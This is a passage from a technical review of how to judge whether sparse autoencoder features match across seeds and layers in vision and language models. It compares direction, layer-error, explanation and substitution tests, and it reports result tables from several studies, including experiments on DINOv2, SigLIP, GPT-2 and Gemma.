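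Differences in strength alone cause less error. When Bal refitted SAE coefficients to undo shrinkage, those of an SAE with an L1 penalty rose by 22.5%, while those of a TopK SAE hardly changed. If a feature and its match differed only in strength, by 22.5%, *r* would be 1.225 and the error about 0.05.

Li predicted that a pair would pass the output test if its layer error was at most 0.25. The comparison rule used only directions. It required a decoder cosine of at least 0.96 and an encoder cosine of at least 0.71, with both thresholds fitted in the development setting. The table gives the number of wrong predictions among 2,560 pairs. Its last row counts the pairs for which the output test gave different results on the two halves of the images.

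| | DINOv2, layer 6 | SigLIP, layer 11 | DINOv2, layer 11, half width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction rule | 57 | 66 | 86 |
| Layer rule | 34 | 23 | 34 |
| Output test, between halves | 28 | 41 | 46 |

The layer rule is about as accurate as the noise in the output test allows. Li added it after seeing the outcomes, but it also made fewer errors than the direction rule on new images and on a second sample of features. On the new images, a rule that used only ρ was wrong on 41, 57 and 45 pairs in the three settings, compared with 65, 56 and 81 for the direction rule. Knowing when two features fire was therefore more useful than knowing both of their directions in two settings, and about as useful in the other.

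The layer rule works because similar changes at one layer usually lead to similar changes later. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* makes this precise for small edits. If the later layers act like a fixed matrix *J*, then

$$\text{similarity of effects}=\rho\times\cos(Jd,\,Jd')$$

where the similarity is a cosine taken over all inputs. With ρ = 0.6, it can't exceed 0.6, whatever the directions are. But *J* can change the angle between two directions. If the output depends only on the second coordinate, removing a feature with the direction (1, 0) does nothing, while removing one with the direction (0.95, 0.31) has an effect, although their cosine is 0.95. If the output depends only on the sum of the coordinates, removing (1, 0) and removing (0, 1) have the same effect, although the directions are perpendicular.

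Li found a real pair on which the layer rule fails. The pair's layer error is 0.178 but its output error is 0.451, and the disagreement persisted on a third set of images. Accepting such a pair would mislead a researcher about the result of an edit, which is worse than losing a match by rejecting a good pair. At layer 6, the output test took about a second per pair and the layer rule a hundredth of a second, so Li recommends screening with the layer rule and running the output test where the final effect matters.

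Unlike *c*, both ρ and *r* depend on the inputs as well as the weights. Two features may fire together on one kind of input and separately on another, so a pair that passes on everyday photographs might fail on medical scans.

### Matching explanations

Another way to check a match is to compare what the two features seem to mean. The section on matching gave the similarity ratings that Song and colleagues obtained for the explanations of matched features in the two highest bands of cosines. The full results are:

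| Decoder cosine | Average rating, out of 10 | Share of matched pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.58 to 1 | 8.28 | 83% |
| 0.34 to 0.58 | 4.12 | 9% |
| 0.20 to 0.34 | 3.27 | 6% |
| 0.11 to 0.20 | 2.19 | 2% |
| 0.07 to 0.11 | 1.71 | 0.2% |

Each average comes from only 20 sampled pairs, but the trend is clear. Decoder cosine therefore gives some information about features' meaning as well as their geometry. Song and colleagues caution that similar explanations only partly indicate whether features are equally useful for steering a model or tracing its computations.

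A single explanation can fit features whose effects differ considerably. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* describes two features from different seeds in a tiny language model trained on children's stories. Both fire most strongly on "mom", "dad" and "my", so an explanation such as "family words" would fit both. The paper's optimal-transport method, which distributes each feature's squared activation among the features of the other SAE, assigned 99% of the first feature's total to the second, but this made up only 55% of the second feature's total. The second feature therefore also does a good deal that the first does not.

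Li found that two features can share a label and still have clearly different effects. Li named a vision feature after an object category, such as "dog", if that category accounted for at least half of the feature's activation. More than nine in ten features had no name, which left too few named features for the comparison Li had planned. Among pairs in which both features had a name, the names agreed in all 201 pairs that passed the output test and in 29 of the 30 that failed it.

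### Ranking matching methods by effect

Scoring matches by their effects instead of by cosine similarity or explanations could also change which matching method looks best. Gerasimov and colleagues cite an anonymous 2026 benchmark that uses ablation effects and substitution tests to compare cosine and optimal-transport matching between seeds. A substitution test replaces the original feature with its match in the reconstruction and measures how well the model still works.

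*Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* reports a substitution test on language models, but between layers rather than seeds. The table gives the model's loss after substitution (lower is better).

| Layers | Transport | Cosine | SAE Match | Cosine, chained | SAE Match, chained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 5 and 11 | 3.806 | 3.810 | 3.800 | 3.808 | 3.808 |
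| GPT-2, 0 and 11 | 3.828 | 3.855 | 3.833 | 3.831 | 3.911 |
| Gemma 2 2B, 12 and 13 | 2.74784 | 2.74774 | 2.74781 | – | – |
| Gemma 2 2B, 0 and 25 | 2.74866 | 2.74884 | 2.74874 | 2.74889 | 2.74863 |

The methods rank differently on loss than on similarity of meaning. Transport was ahead in all four of these comparisons when a language model judged the explanations, but it had the lowest loss in only one. For layers 12 and 13 of Gemma, cosine had the lower loss, although the judge found far fewer of its pairs similar. For layers 0 and 11 of GPT-2, chained cosine matches had lower loss than direct ones but did worse on meaning.

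Most of these gaps are too small to show that one method is better. On Gemma, the losses for the methods in the table differ by less than 0.0003, and the paper gives no error bars for them. The test covers only 100 pairs per comparison, and replacing so few features may barely affect the model. For layers 12 and 13, the best method by explained variance is not the best by loss; explained variance is 0.7196 for transport and 0.7181 for cosine. The test can still detect some bad matches. Between layers 5 and 11 of GPT-2, choosing partners by their estimated influence on the target feature raised the loss to 3.955.

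*Where You Measure Decides What You Measure* (2026) tests whether a ranking of a language model's features by effect would stay the same with another dictionary. It measures each feature's effect by removing that feature alone and recording the change in the next-token predictions. The dictionaries start from the same weights so that feature numbers stay comparable. This makes them more alike than dictionaries from different seeds, so the instability between them is a lower bound on the instability across seeds.

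A feature that recurs reliably may still not affect the behaviour a researcher wants to explain. Fujisawa and Kondo, in *Variant-specific crosscoder features are seed-stable but not detectably task-causal*, compared the language model Qwen3-4B with a version fine-tuned on mathematics. Crosscoder features specific to one version recurred across seeds. But in 100 paired tests, the effect of removing them was not detectably more specific to the task than the effect of removing random features of similar magnitude.

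### Replacing one feature with several

If a feature has no good match, several features of the other SAE together might have the same effect. The simplest case is a clean split, where four features share the original's direction and each accounts for a quarter of its activity, with no overlap. For any one of them, *c* = 1 and both *r* and ρ are 0.5, so the layer error is 1 + 0.25 − 0.5 = 0.75. Removing all four subtracts exactly what removing the original does, so the error is zero.

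Li looked for such replacements in two ways. The first was to add features greedily, one at a time and up to eight, choosing whichever most reduced the layer error. The second was to fit a weighted sum of all the second SAE's features using ridge regression, a form of least squares that penalises large weights. The table shows how many pairs passed the output test.

| Replacement | DINOv2, layer 6 | SigLIP, layer 11 | DINOv2, layer 11, half width |
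|---|---|---|---|
| Single match | 304 | 1,057 | 1,790 |
| Greedy selection | 304 | 1,058 | 1,795 |
| Ridge regression | 345 | 1,104 | 1,852 |

Groups helped very little. Where the single match was weak, at most 11 pairs per setting passed, out of 544 to 2,048, even with ridge regression. Clean splits therefore seem to be rare between these SAEs. They might be more common between dictionaries of different widths, which Li didn't compare.

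This seems to conflict with Li's study of attribution graphs in Pythia-70M, where combinations of features translated effects much better than single matches did. The two studies use different models and SAEs, and they also measure success differently. Li's graph score counts partial agreement, whereas in the other study a combination can lower the output error from 0.9 to 0.4 and still count as a failure.

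In Gerasimov and colleagues' crowded plane, a group can fail even though both SAEs cover the same space. One SAE has features at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and the other at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. For an activation of length 1 at 0 degrees, the first SAE uses its 0-degree feature, and the second uses its 60- and 300-degree features, each with a coefficient of 1. Removing the first SAE's feature subtracts the same vector as removing the second SAE's pair.

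For an activation at 60 degrees, the first SAE uses its 0- and 120-degree features, and the second uses only its 60-degree feature. Removing the first SAE's 0-degree feature leaves the 120-degree feature in place, but removing the second SAE's pair deletes the whole activation. If activations at 300, 0 and 60 degrees are equally common, the layer error is 0.67, and the best fixed weights reduce it only to 0.56.

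Removing all three features of one SAE would always subtract the same vector as removing all three of the other, because both sets reconstruct everything in the plane. A group can therefore replace another group even where it can't replace any single feature. Li's replacements always started from one feature, so they don't show how often whole groups in two trained SAEs have the same effect.
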